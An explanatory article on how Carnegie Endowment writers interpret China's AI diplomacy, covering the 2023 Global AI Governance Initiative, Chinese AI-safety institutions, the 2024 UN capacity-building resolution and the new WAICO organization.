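# Carnegie Endowment analysis of China's Global AI Governance Initiative and UN diplomacy

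## Who at Carnegie writes on China's AI diplomacy, and the argument that it has changed course

The Global AI Governance Initiative is a short statement of principles on how countries should govern artificial intelligence (AI) together. Chinese President Xi Jinping introduced it in October 2023, and the Chinese government has since followed it with a UN resolution, an international action plan and a new intergovernmental organization. Writers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, have tried to work out from these steps what Beijing wants. One of them argues that Chinese diplomacy has changed course, and that China, which used to seek influence by selling networks and equipment, now also wants to rewrite the rules.

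The steps took less than three years. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the principles in *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) on 20 October 2023. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, computing infrastructure, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI. The same year China and Zambia set up a Group of Friends, an informal group of UN member states that supports capacity-building. In Shanghai on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented the thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that representatives of 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026.

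### The authors and where they stand

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer direct Carnegie's China AI Initiative, a research project unrelated to the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative. Its staff work from Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data, according to Carnegie's *China AI Initiative* page, and they cover robotics, domestic regulation and relations with the United States.

Sheehan is a senior fellow who lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016, according to the Carnegie Endowment's profile, *Matt Sheehan*. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) found that safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities, but he did not think it could be separated from geopolitical competition and the drive for technological progress.

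Singer specializes in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. He convenes "Track 2" dialogues, unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Scott Singer* profile lists him as lead writer of the report that informed California's law on frontier AI. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied China's AI safety body and the domestic and geopolitical difficulties it faces. Singer (2026) urged Washington and Beijing to open talks at once, arguing that the two must lay the foundation for any global conversation about AI. He both studies China and advocates negotiating with it, which may affect his judgment of how sincere Chinese officials are about risk.

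Arindrajit Basu comes from a different direction. He is a doctoral candidate at Leiden University, where he works on sovereignty and disputes over order in cyberspace, and a consultant on digitalization and human rights for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). The argument about a change of course is his: Basu (2026), in *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, made it in May 2026 for the Digital Democracy Network, a group of thinkers and activists that Carnegie's program on democracy and conflict brings together. That program promotes "pro-democratic uses of new technologies". Basu accordingly spends little time on whether Chinese leaders fear dangerous AI, and a good deal on what their influence might do to liberal norms. (Norms here are shared expectations about how states should behave, which need not be legally binding.)

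Carnegie takes no institutional position on public policy. Its articles carry a notice that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect those of Carnegie, its staff or its trustees. The judgments it publishes on China's AI diplomacy are therefore those of Sheehan, Singer, Basu and a few others.

### Basu's argument

Basu starts with the internet of the 1990s, when American diplomats promoted a lightly regulated network with open flows of information and "multistakeholder" governance, in which companies, engineers and civil society share authority with governments. The Chinese government distrusted this arrangement from the beginning and preferred state-centric governance, in which governments hold the authority. On Basu's account, it had to accept the American norms abroad while it built the Great Firewall, the system that censors foreign online content, at home. Few other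 governments wanted a similar system. Many have since begun shutting down or filtering the internet, including India and Indonesia as well as Iran and Russia. Basu attributes this mostly to domestic politics rather than to China's example, but he thinks it gives authoritarian governments an opening to challenge the internet's liberal origins.

Basu writes that Beijing historically sought influence by exporting infrastructure "rather than relying on normative diplomacy". It did so through the Digital Silk Road, the digital branch of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of infrastructure projects abroad. Chinese companies sold 5G networks and facial recognition systems across Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, often more cheaply than Western competitors. Basu argues that this gave Beijing leverage over how countries deploy the technology and which technical standards they follow,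 and he mentions allegations that suppliers left backdoors for espionage.

Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, explains the leverage in more detail in *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (2026). Thibaut describes how Chinese firms bundle telecom networks, data centers, cloud services and applications. A government that has bought one layer has reason to buy the next from the same source, because the parts work together and switching gets more expensive with each purchase. By 2021, Huawei had built half of Africa's 3G networks and about 70 percent of its 4G networks.

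Greene and Triolo (2020) give reason to doubt that all this amounted to a strategy. Their article *Will China Control the Global Internet Via its Digital Silk Road?*, which Carnegie also carries on its site, compares the Digital Silk Road to a franchise. Companies put the label on projects they wanted to pursue anyway, hoping for political favor and perhaps loans, while Beijing stayed out of daily operations but stepped in where it saw a strategic interest. Huawei and ZTE were building networks abroad well before the label existed. Greene and Triolo also thought that demand from buyers drove the spread of Chinese surveillance technology more than any master plan did. If they are right, part of what Basu treats as the first phase of Chinese diplomacy was ordinary business, and Beijing had only a loose policy to pivot away from. They did expect Beijing's coordinating role to grow.

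In the third step Basu describes, China continues its exports and also campaigns for norms and institutions. He points to the 2024 resolution, the Group of Friends, and the action plan, in which the Chinese government calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance. He expects China to settle positions with friendly states in WAICO before taking them to the UN. He calls the exports and the diplomacy "two sides of the same coin": technology and training expand China's material power, and the work at the UN makes its state-centric approach look legitimate. The audience is the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. American withdrawal makes China's diplomacy easier. The Trump administration has cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy staff and left the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber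 Expertise, which helps countries build their cyber capacity.

Basu compares this campaign with what the United States did for the internet, when it created a regime that reflected democratic values and also benefited Western companies. The complaint that internet governance favors Western companies is an old one. McKune (2015), in *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security*, recounts a dispute at a 2012 telecommunications conference in Dubai, where the United States defended the multistakeholder model. Russia, China and many developing countries answered that this model naturally favors the West, given the size of American technology companies and the role of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names and addresses. Giving companies a say in governance helps the country with the biggest companies, even if nobody intended it to.

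The comparison is a fair account of motive but less useful as a forecast. American diplomats in the 1990s had few serious rivals and were defending arrangements that had grown up around a largely American network. China is trying to shape rules for a technology in which the United States is at least its equal, and, as Basu says, the governments China courts can also deal with Washington and Brussels.

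### Chinese norm diplomacy before 2023

The weak point in Basu's sequence is the claim that China did not practise normative diplomacy until recently. In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN Secretary-General a draft code of conduct for information security, in the form of a General Assembly resolution. The text, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 12 September 2011 from the Permanent Representatives* (2011), has much in common with the later AI diplomacy. Its sponsors reaffirmed that "policy authority for Internet-related public issues is the sovereign right of States". They wanted a multilateral system to manage the internet and a leading role for the UN in writing norms. States could sign up voluntarily, and those that did would also pledge to help developing countries with capacity-building and to close the digital divide.

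Some of this was older or came from outside China. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, noticed at the time that the preamble borrowed heavily from the World Summit on the Information Society, including the line about sovereign authority. McKune traces the ideas to Russia, which brought information security to the General Assembly in 1998 and proposed principles for it a year later. They then developed within the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional body that includes both Russia and China. China may still have been more than a junior partner, since McKune also notes that its government presented both versions of the code to the UN, and that Chinese officials often cited the code as proof of good faith when other countries accused them of hacking.

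By the second version, in January 2015, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan had joined the sponsors (United Nations, *Letter dated 9 January 2015 from the Permanent Representatives*, 2015). The language on governance was firmer: states "must play the same role in" running the internet and carry equal responsibility for it. The sponsors also revised the text to win over doubters, a fairly practiced piece of norm diplomacy. They dropped a phrase that made online rights depend on national law, an easy target for critics, and added a reference to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. McKune was not reassured, because the sponsors quoted mainly the passage that allows governments to restrict expression.

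In September 2020 Foreign Minister Wang Yi launched a Global Data Security Initiative with eight commitments, including respect for other countries' jurisdiction over data and a ban on backdoors in products. Wang hoped it would serve as a "blueprint" for international rules, according to a *Translation* (2020) by DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and explains Chinese technology policy. Many observers read the proposal as a reply to the Clean Network, the first Trump administration's campaign to keep Chinese technology out of global internet infrastructure. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2022) traces China's later promotion of the initiative, which slowed markedly in 2021. Xi stressed security to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and the digital economy to the G20, and Russia, Pakistan, Tanzania, Ecuador, the Arab League and Southeast Asian countries gave some form of support.

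This episode fits poorly with the idea of two successive phases. When American pressure threatened sales of Chinese equipment, the Chinese government proposed norms that protected those exports, because the equipment would count as trustworthy under them. Official writing on the Digital Silk Road also combined exports with norms. Carrozza (2025), in *Discourse and Norms along China’s Digital Silk Road*, examined a wide range of Chinese texts and found that they present the project as a vehicle for "cyber sovereignty", the doctrine that each state controls the internet within its borders, as well as a way to connect people. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2024) likewise describes partnerships in which China offered its own model of governance as best practice, often in the guise of innovation centers or exchanges.

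China was proposing norms for AI nearly two years before the Global AI Governance Initiative. In December 2021, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued a paper on military uses of AI, the *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). In November 2022, China submitted a paper on AI ethics to a meeting of the states that belong to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, according to *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2022) in the state-owned China Daily. The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) asked governments to keep AI under human control and to oppose "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' technological development. It also called for an international agreement on AI ethics and a widely accepted framework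 of governance.

Scholars had noticed the ambition by then. *Shaping AI's Future?*, an article whose latest sources date from December 2021, describes it as part of a broader shift in Chinese foreign policy. Deng Xiaoping had advised the country to keep a low profile and never claim leadership. The 2008 financial crisis set off a debate about that advice, and after Xi took power in 2012 a more assertive line won out. AI looked promising because its institutions did not exist yet, whereas those of the world economy were decades old. On this reading, China set out to shape norms about ten years before the date Basu's essay implies, but the article found that geopolitics and liberal democratic values left it little space to lead.

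### What is left of the pivot

Basu's essay also contains a milder version of the thesis that holds up better. He writes that a more holistic strategy now "complemented" the exports, and near the end he refers to a decade of Chinese and Russian cyber diplomacy, which is hard to square with his earlier remark about relying on infrastructure. His argument has independent support if it is read as a claim about a change in emphasis. Thibaut finds that the Digital Silk Road meant cables, telecom networks and smart cities from 2015 to 2019, nearly vanished from the central government's rhetoric under American pressure, and returned in 2023 with a stress on services, technology diplomacy and AI governance. In October 2023, the same month China announced the Initiative, Xi spoke of a move from "hard connectivity to soft connectivity".

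The exports continued. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, worry about Chinese governance proposals because they expect the proposals to lower barriers for Chinese companies selling AI models abroad and raise costs for American ones.

The larger change is that China's diplomacy now produces more concrete results. Neither code of conduct became a General Assembly resolution, and the data security initiative lost momentum within about a year. The 2024 resolution on AI passed by consensus, and WAICO has a founding treaty, a headquarters and members. Xinhua reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. A standing organization can keep convening governments, which a list of principles cannot do. China's partners have also changed. It proposed the codes with Russia and four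 Central Asian neighbors, but it leads the Group of Friends with Zambia.

American retreat probably explains less of this shift than Basu suggests. The Initiative and the resolution both came before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, so the retreat could not have started the shift, though it could have helped China continue it.

The older record partly supports Basu's claim that China wants the rules for AI to mirror the Communist Party's domestic norms. He quotes no Chinese official to that effect and infers the aim from what China does in public. A government that has argued since 2011 for state authority over the internet very likely wants the same for AI. But the codes and the 2022 paper defend each state's right to choose its own system, so the documents from before 2023 are good evidence only that China wants other governments to be free to censor, not that it wants them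 to censor as China does.

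## The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative: safety concern or a seat at the table

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries in China's infrastructure program. The British government was due to host an AI Safety Summit, mostly about frontier AI, at Bletchley Park two weeks later. The Initiative has something for both audiences. Its proposals on testing and human control would have sounded familiar at Bletchley, while its complaints about technological blocs are plainly directed at the United States. Carnegie's authors have argued since 2024 about how seriously to take its safety proposals.

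### What the text contains

The English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has a short preamble and eleven paragraphs of proposals. Most of the safety content is in the fifth, where the Chinese government proposes "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with separate management for different tiers and categories of system so that regulators can respond quickly. It also says developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict, and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". In other paragraphs, the government proposes joint work against misuse by terrorists and organized criminals, urges major powers to be prudent about military AI, and encourages technology that reduces AI risks. The text also covers privacy, discrimination and ethics review.

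All of this is very general. The text does not mention catastrophic risk or frontier models, list dangerous capabilities to test for, or designate a body to do the testing.

In the fourth paragraph, the drafters criticize American policy without naming any country. They want all states to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their "size, strength, or social system". They oppose "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. A year earlier, Washington had restricted exports of the advanced chips needed to train large models. Singer and Sheehan (2025) write in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the controls looked at the time like a major and possibly existential threat to Chinese AI, but had only a modest effect. In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*,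 a column written soon after Xi's speech, Huang connects the paragraph with remarks that China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, made to the Security Council in July 2023. Zhang accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological hegemony.

The paragraph on sovereignty is harder to classify. Suppliers of AI products must respect other countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws", and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's "social systems and social order". Under this rule, an American company offering a chatbot in a country with censorship would have to censor the chatbot. To Huang, the paragraph recalls the fear of losing control that Chinese policymakers expressed after the release of ChatGPT. It is also a safety clause for a government that treats uncontrolled information as a threat, though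 few of the delegates at Bletchley would have described it that way.

In the last paragraph of the Initiative, the Chinese government asks for more "representation and voice" for developing countries and supports discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. Huang points out that developing countries have much more influence there than in the G7 or the OECD. The government also welcomes companies, civil organizations and individuals, and uses the phrase "multiple stakeholders", which doesn't fit well with Basu's description of a state-centric campaign. But decisions would need consensus and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", so governments would probably still make the final decisions. Five days after the speech, China asked the UN to circulate the Initiative as a General Assembly document (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October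 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*).

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarized the initiative's "core components" on the day of the speech in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The summary mentions exclusive groups, risk-based testing, the UN and help for developing countries. It omits the sentence about human control, on which much of the later Western interpretation relies.

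### Safety or security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In discussions of AI, it can refer to the extreme risks that worry Western safety researchers, to a model's cybersecurity, or to "content security", which means keeping politically sensitive material out of a model's output. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context leaves the meaning unclear.

The official English version of the Initiative uses "security", although earlier Chinese statements had used "safety". Huang thought this might signal a turn toward more practical concerns, but a translator's word choice is weak evidence for that. *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) observes that Chinese policy documents switch between the two words, and not always logically.

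The ambiguity matters most for the proposal on testing. A British official in 2023 would have taken it to mean checking whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a pathogen. China's July 2023 rules for generative AI already required *anquan* evaluations, which focused mainly on politically sensitive content, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Both governments could therefore endorse "testing and assessment" but mean quite different tests.

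"Controllable", also common in Chinese AI policy, is ambiguous too. Sheehan explains that in the 2010s it meant roughly that the Chinese state should control the technology it depended on. In the early 2020s it also came to cover the risk of humanity losing control of AI, and officials now also use it for industrial systems that go wrong. The sentence about keeping AI "under human control" is less ambiguous than either word because its Chinese wording refers explicitly to humans. It is therefore the best evidence in the Initiative for concern about advanced AI, and Sheehan's interpretation relies on it.

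### Real concern or fear of exclusion

Sheehan traced the sentence to September 2021, when an expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology published six ethical norms for AI. One included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan considered this the first hint that worries about frontier AI had reached policymakers, but the norms were soft law from a single ministry and did not necessarily represent the leadership's views. Two years later, nearly the same words appeared in an initiative that Xi introduced in person. Sheehan took this to mean that the top of the Communist Party had endorsed the principle of human control.

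Some of the same people worked on both the science and the policy. Xue Lan, a technology policy scholar at Tsinghua University, chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 norms. In October 2023, Xue and the computer scientist Andrew Yao joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, in a paper warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. Sheehan argues that senior academics have more influence on policy in China than in the United States, where technology executives dominate the debate. It is plausible that the sentence reached Xi's text by this route, but the evidence is limited to similar wording and overlapping personnel, and Sheehan cites nobody who saw the drafting.

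A few weeks after Xi's speech, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, attended the Bletchley summit. China and 28 other parties, including the United States and the European Union, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and called for international cooperation, but took on no new obligations.

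Sheehan offered two explanations for the signature without choosing between them. Chinese leaders may have shared the concerns in the declaration, or they may have signed to keep their seat at the table, since Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about being cut out of international governance. That worry had some basis, because Britain's decision to invite China was controversial, as Singer and colleagues recount.

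Both explanations could easily be true, and signing a declaration that required no sacrifice is weak evidence for either. Sheehan next looked at China's domestic policy, which is more telling because a government that only wanted a seat at the table would have little reason to constrain its own companies. In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for several years, called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese text again uses *anquan*, but this time the context helps clarify the meaning. The clause follows food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity in a passage on public safety, while a separate section covers AI-generated content. Sheehan concluded that the party had large-scale threats to the public in mind.

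It remained unclear which ones. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations". An article in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, came closer to Western safety research by calling for work on "frontier safety technology". Singer and colleagues later identified its author as a senior official in Jiangsu Province, so it is weaker evidence of thinking in Beijing than its place of publication suggests. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that jobs have meanwhile become a much bigger worry for ordinary people, and probably for senior officials too.

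In 2024, Sheehan concluded that evidence of Chinese concern about extreme risks was "mounting". He based this on scientific papers, public statements, regulations and party documents, some of which he translated himself. The signs he named to watch for included whether Beijing would create or strengthen institutions for frontier safety and whether regulators would require developers to test for extreme risks. If neither happened, the case for real concern would look considerably weaker.

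### What Beijing did at home

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in February 2025, on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had founded. Singer and colleagues studied it through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents, and found that its main job was to represent China abroad.

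CnAISDA is a network of existing organizations, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. In mid-2025 it did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget, and its website seemed to exist only in English. The British institute had an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA does not test models itself, but several of its members do, in some cases checking whether a model would advise a user on making dangerous chemicals. The word "safety" comes before "development" in the association's English name but after it in the Chinese name.

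All this supports the seat-at-the-table explanation, which Singer and colleagues mostly accept for the leadership. They write that government support for CnAISDA "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". They think the founders have different motives. Yao, one of the leading figures, told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". A document that CnAISDA presented in Paris proposes early warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

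This improves on the choice Sheehan posed, which treated China as a single actor. Scientists frightened by AI and officials who want a delegation can support the same organization for different reasons. The finding about sincerity is probably the weaker part, since people who have staked their reputations on AI safety benefit from appearing sincere and influential to foreign researchers. Yao's warnings to Chinese audiences give it some support.

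Singer and colleagues also saw signs that China's leaders were taking AI safety more seriously. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi warned of unprecedented risks from AI, and the official summary called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed domestic safety commitments similar to those that international developers made in Seoul in 2024. Singer and colleagues proposed the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as an early test of how seriously leaders would engage with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. Li Qiang presented the action plan there, including its safety clauses. A rule requiring Chinese developers to test for catastrophic risks would be stronger evidence against their conclusion about motives, because it would burden Chinese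 companies and do little for China's standing abroad.

A year later, there was no clear sign of such a rule. Sheehan judged in July 2026 that Chinese work on testing for and preventing loss of control was at a relatively early stage. He also warned safety researchers not to read too much into the term "emergency response", because China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with content.

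The Initiative had some domestic use from the start. In November 2023 Gao Lin, an official at China's internet regulator, suggested using it to guide technical standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization. Gao's other suggestions were about publicity and international exchange.

Singer and Sheehan place the Initiative in a longer history of domestic policy. They argue that Beijing favors growth when it feels technologically weak and reasserts control when it feels strong. In their account, China promoted AI with little regulation from 2017 to early 2020, cracked down on technology companies until late 2022, and then eased controls after ChatGPT showed how far behind China was. The weak economy was another reason to ease them, with growth of 3.1 percent in 2022 and youth unemployment of 21.3 percent in June 2023. Regulators had wanted AI developers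 to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data and outputs, but softened the rules after scholars and companies objected.

Xi proposed risk-based testing to the world just as his own regulators were easing off. This was not hypocritical, because they were mostly easing controls on content. China also felt behind at the time, which explains why it complained about barriers in the Initiative's fourth paragraph.

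The cycle itself is less well supported. Singer and Sheehan cite regulations, economic and investment data, press reports and details such as the order in which ministries sign a rule, but they have only three completed periods. The crackdown also began in 2020, when growth fell to 2.3 percent, though growth soon rebounded. Since DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, technological confidence has been high and the economy weak, so their two drivers point in opposite directions. They admit that this makes Beijing hard to predict. It also makes the theory hard to refute for now, because either tightening or loosening would fit. Tighter control when technological confidence and the economy were both weak would count against it.

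### Dealing with Washington

By July 2026 the US and Chinese governments had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, and Sheehan (2026) had proposed "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. This approach does not require anyone to settle Beijing's motives first. Each country would reduce risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and binding agreements would be welcome but not necessary. The two countries would share some methods for detecting dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to discover new pathogens or evade human control, and each would learn roughly what precautions the other takes.

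Sheehan thinks a technical conversation soon shows whether the other side has thought hard about a risk, and he does not want American officials to trust Chinese assurances. He also rules out trading chips for safety, and says that if Chinese officials only want looser export controls, "we should walk away". Technical talks effectively test whether Beijing is concerned about safety or wants a seat at the table, and its record in them is poor. Singer and Sheehan describe how the talks stalled in Geneva in May 2024, when the Americans brought technical experts to discuss safety and the Chinese delegation consisted more of foreign affairs officials with other priorities. The 2026 essay is a policy argument with little new evidence about Chinese intentions, and Sheehan concedes that dialogue guarantees nothing. If Chinese officials could discuss tests in detail while their government still did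 nothing at home, that would undermine his argument, because the officials' understanding would be a poor guide to what their government does.

Xi's speech in Shanghai that month combined the same themes as the Initiative. He repeated the sentence about human control and then criticized "overstretching the national security concept", which Sheehan took as a dig at the United States. Near the end, Xi called for constantly improving measures "to forestall loss of control", which was odd in a speech aimed largely at developing countries and foreign business. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* concluded that Xi had put technical safety at the top of the policy agenda. It also cited a Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's best models, which would be hard to reconcile with the Initiative's promise of open-source AI for everyone.

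The fear of exclusion returned in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI and tighter chip controls on China. The Chinese foreign ministry called this "fearmongering". State media went further and described the plan as a thinly veiled attempt to shut China out of international AI governance, according to *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026). This complaint is much the same as the one about "exclusive groups" in 2023.

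Sheehan and Zhuang nonetheless argue that China has not rejected a slowdown outright. They examined official statements, editorials and coverage in the technology and business press, and spoke with people in Chinese AI policy. State media mostly attacked the way Amodei wrote about China and said little about slowing down itself. Specialists tended to doubt Amodei's motives or the plan's feasibility, and some influential ones privately expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in slowing down. Readers cannot check those private conversations, but some of the state media coverage fits the argument. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the nationalistic *Global Times*, treats the risks of AI as real and shared, and objects that an American victory in the race would not remove them. *US AI 'slow down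 vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the same paper two days later, quotes experts who see containment of China as a motive on both sides of the American debate.

Like the newspapers, governments showed little appetite for a slowdown. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit that month on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but not on a slowdown. In November *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and it may reflect the journal's view more than a change of policy.

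Sheehan and Zhuang's distinction between skepticism and rejection would not hold if senior Chinese advisers opposed a slowdown on principle, whatever the Americans' motives. One such adviser, Gao Wen, came close to that position on 2 December. He told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another", according to Faisal (2026) in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. Gao heads a major state laboratory and led the Politburo's first study session on AI. He was also Sheehan's early example of Chinese concern, having coauthored a 2021 paper which warned that the default result of self-improving AI would "inevitably be catastrophic" without countermeasures. Gao may see no contradiction, since he described human-level AI as a distant prospect in 2024 and still wanted regulation to make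 AI systems trustworthy when he spoke in Hong Kong.

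## The UN resolution on AI capacity-building and China's work inside the UN

In 2024, Chinese diplomats proposed a UN General Assembly resolution that called for helping poorer countries with AI and left out most of the safety proposals in the Global AI Governance Initiative. The Assembly adopted it on 1 July. Basu considers it part of a campaign to make state-centric governance look legitimate, but the resolution's wording supports that reading less than his essay suggests.

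### What the resolution asks of states

The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is mostly a list of encouragements. Governments should include AI in their national development plans and invest in it. Developed countries, and developing countries that can afford it, should train workers, share knowledge, set up joint laboratories and capacity-building centers, and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", which means the technology's owners can refuse. Other paragraphs cover internet access, bias, fair competition and language diversity in training data. The resolution does not cover military AI.

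The resolution is not binding and sets no funding amounts or targets. Its only firm requirement was that the Secretary-General report on the difficulties developing countries face. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, meaning that no state insisted on a vote. Razdan reported in *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly* that more than 140 states, including the United States, co-sponsored it.

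### Comparison with the American resolution

The General Assembly had already adopted an American-led resolution, the UN's first on AI, on 21 March 2024. China was among its 123 co-sponsors, according to *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024). Zambia, later China's partner in the Group of Friends, was among the 55 states that submitted the draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024).

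The American draft is longer and much more specific about harm. It calls on states to stop using AI systems they cannot operate in line with human rights law. It also encourages them to test systems for risks before deployment, let users report incidents, label AI-generated content and protect personal data. The Chinese resolution has no equivalent clauses and does not mention privacy. It omits even the risk-based testing that Xi had proposed the previous October.

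Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, called the two resolutions complementary, saying the American one was "more general" and the Chinese one was about capacity-building. This is reasonable. The Chinese text reaffirms the American resolution in its preamble, reuses its definition of safe and trustworthy AI almost word for word, and repeats the general commitment to human rights, so it did not need to restate every safeguard.

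Basu describes the Chinese resolution as connecting AI with "national sovereignty", but the word "sovereignty" does not appear in it. The closest it comes is to mention each country's "national needs, policies and priorities", which is routine UN language. The American draft arguably goes further towards recognising sovereignty, since it refers to states' "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches". The Chinese resolution also gives companies, civil society, the media and universities a part in capacity-building alongside governments, and it supports a central role for the UN only in "international development cooperation". The 2011 code of conduct and the 2023 Initiative were far more explicit about sovereignty. Chinese diplomats presumably left that language out of the resolution to get consensus.

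American co-sponsorship is further evidence that the 140 co-sponsors were not endorsing a Chinese model of governance. The Biden administration evidently saw nothing in the text that would legitimize censorship or state control. It may also have been returning a courtesy, since China had co-sponsored the American resolution in March. Co-sponsoring committed it to little, because neither resolution was binding.

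The resolution's call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI proved useful to Beijing. On the day the Assembly adopted the resolution, Fu criticized a proposed US Treasury rule that would restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, and said such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment. The phrase came from the American draft, where it appears in a passage about cooperation among companies, universities and civil society. China's drafters turned it into a separate appeal to the whole international community. They also added a line expressing concern about "actions inconsistent with international law" that could hinder AI development, probably a milder form of the Initiative's complaint about "unilateral coercive measures".

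This is the kind of normative diplomacy Basu has in mind, because China won agreement on vague wording and then interpreted it against American policy. But Fu used that wording to defend China's access to capital and technology, not to spread the Communist Party's rules on speech.

### The capacity-building plan and the Group of Friends

Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced the follow-up in New York on 25 September 2024, at a meeting China hosted with Zambia. Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN* reproduces the speech and the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which sets out five goals and ten actions. The Chinese government offered to help build AI infrastructure and laboratories, develop models for farming and health care, create data resources in other languages and support open-source communities. It promised ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly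 for developing countries. It also offered to share its practices in "AI testing, evaluation, certification, and regulation", the part of the plan most likely to spread Chinese rules as well as Chinese technology.

The plan started slowly, judging by Fu's count the following spring. *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2025) mentions two seminars since the resolution, with over 180 participants from more than 40 countries. One was probably the Shanghai seminar, which took place before Wang announced the plan. Fu may have left out training that other Chinese agencies ran. If not, China still had to hold most of its ten events in the remaining eight months.

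Xi made larger promises in Shanghai in July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) lists 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries over five years, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. China will also develop AI cooperation centers with BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and the regional bodies of Africa, the Arab states, Southeast Asia, and Latin America and the Caribbean. It already had a center with Laos and, since January 2025, one for BRICS in Shanghai.

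Five thousand places is a modest number. If China divided them evenly among the 134 members of the G77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, each would get seven or eight a year. That could still matter in a small country where a dozen officials write all the digital policy, but it is too few to train a workforce. The regional centers could matter more if they offer computing power rather than mostly conferences.

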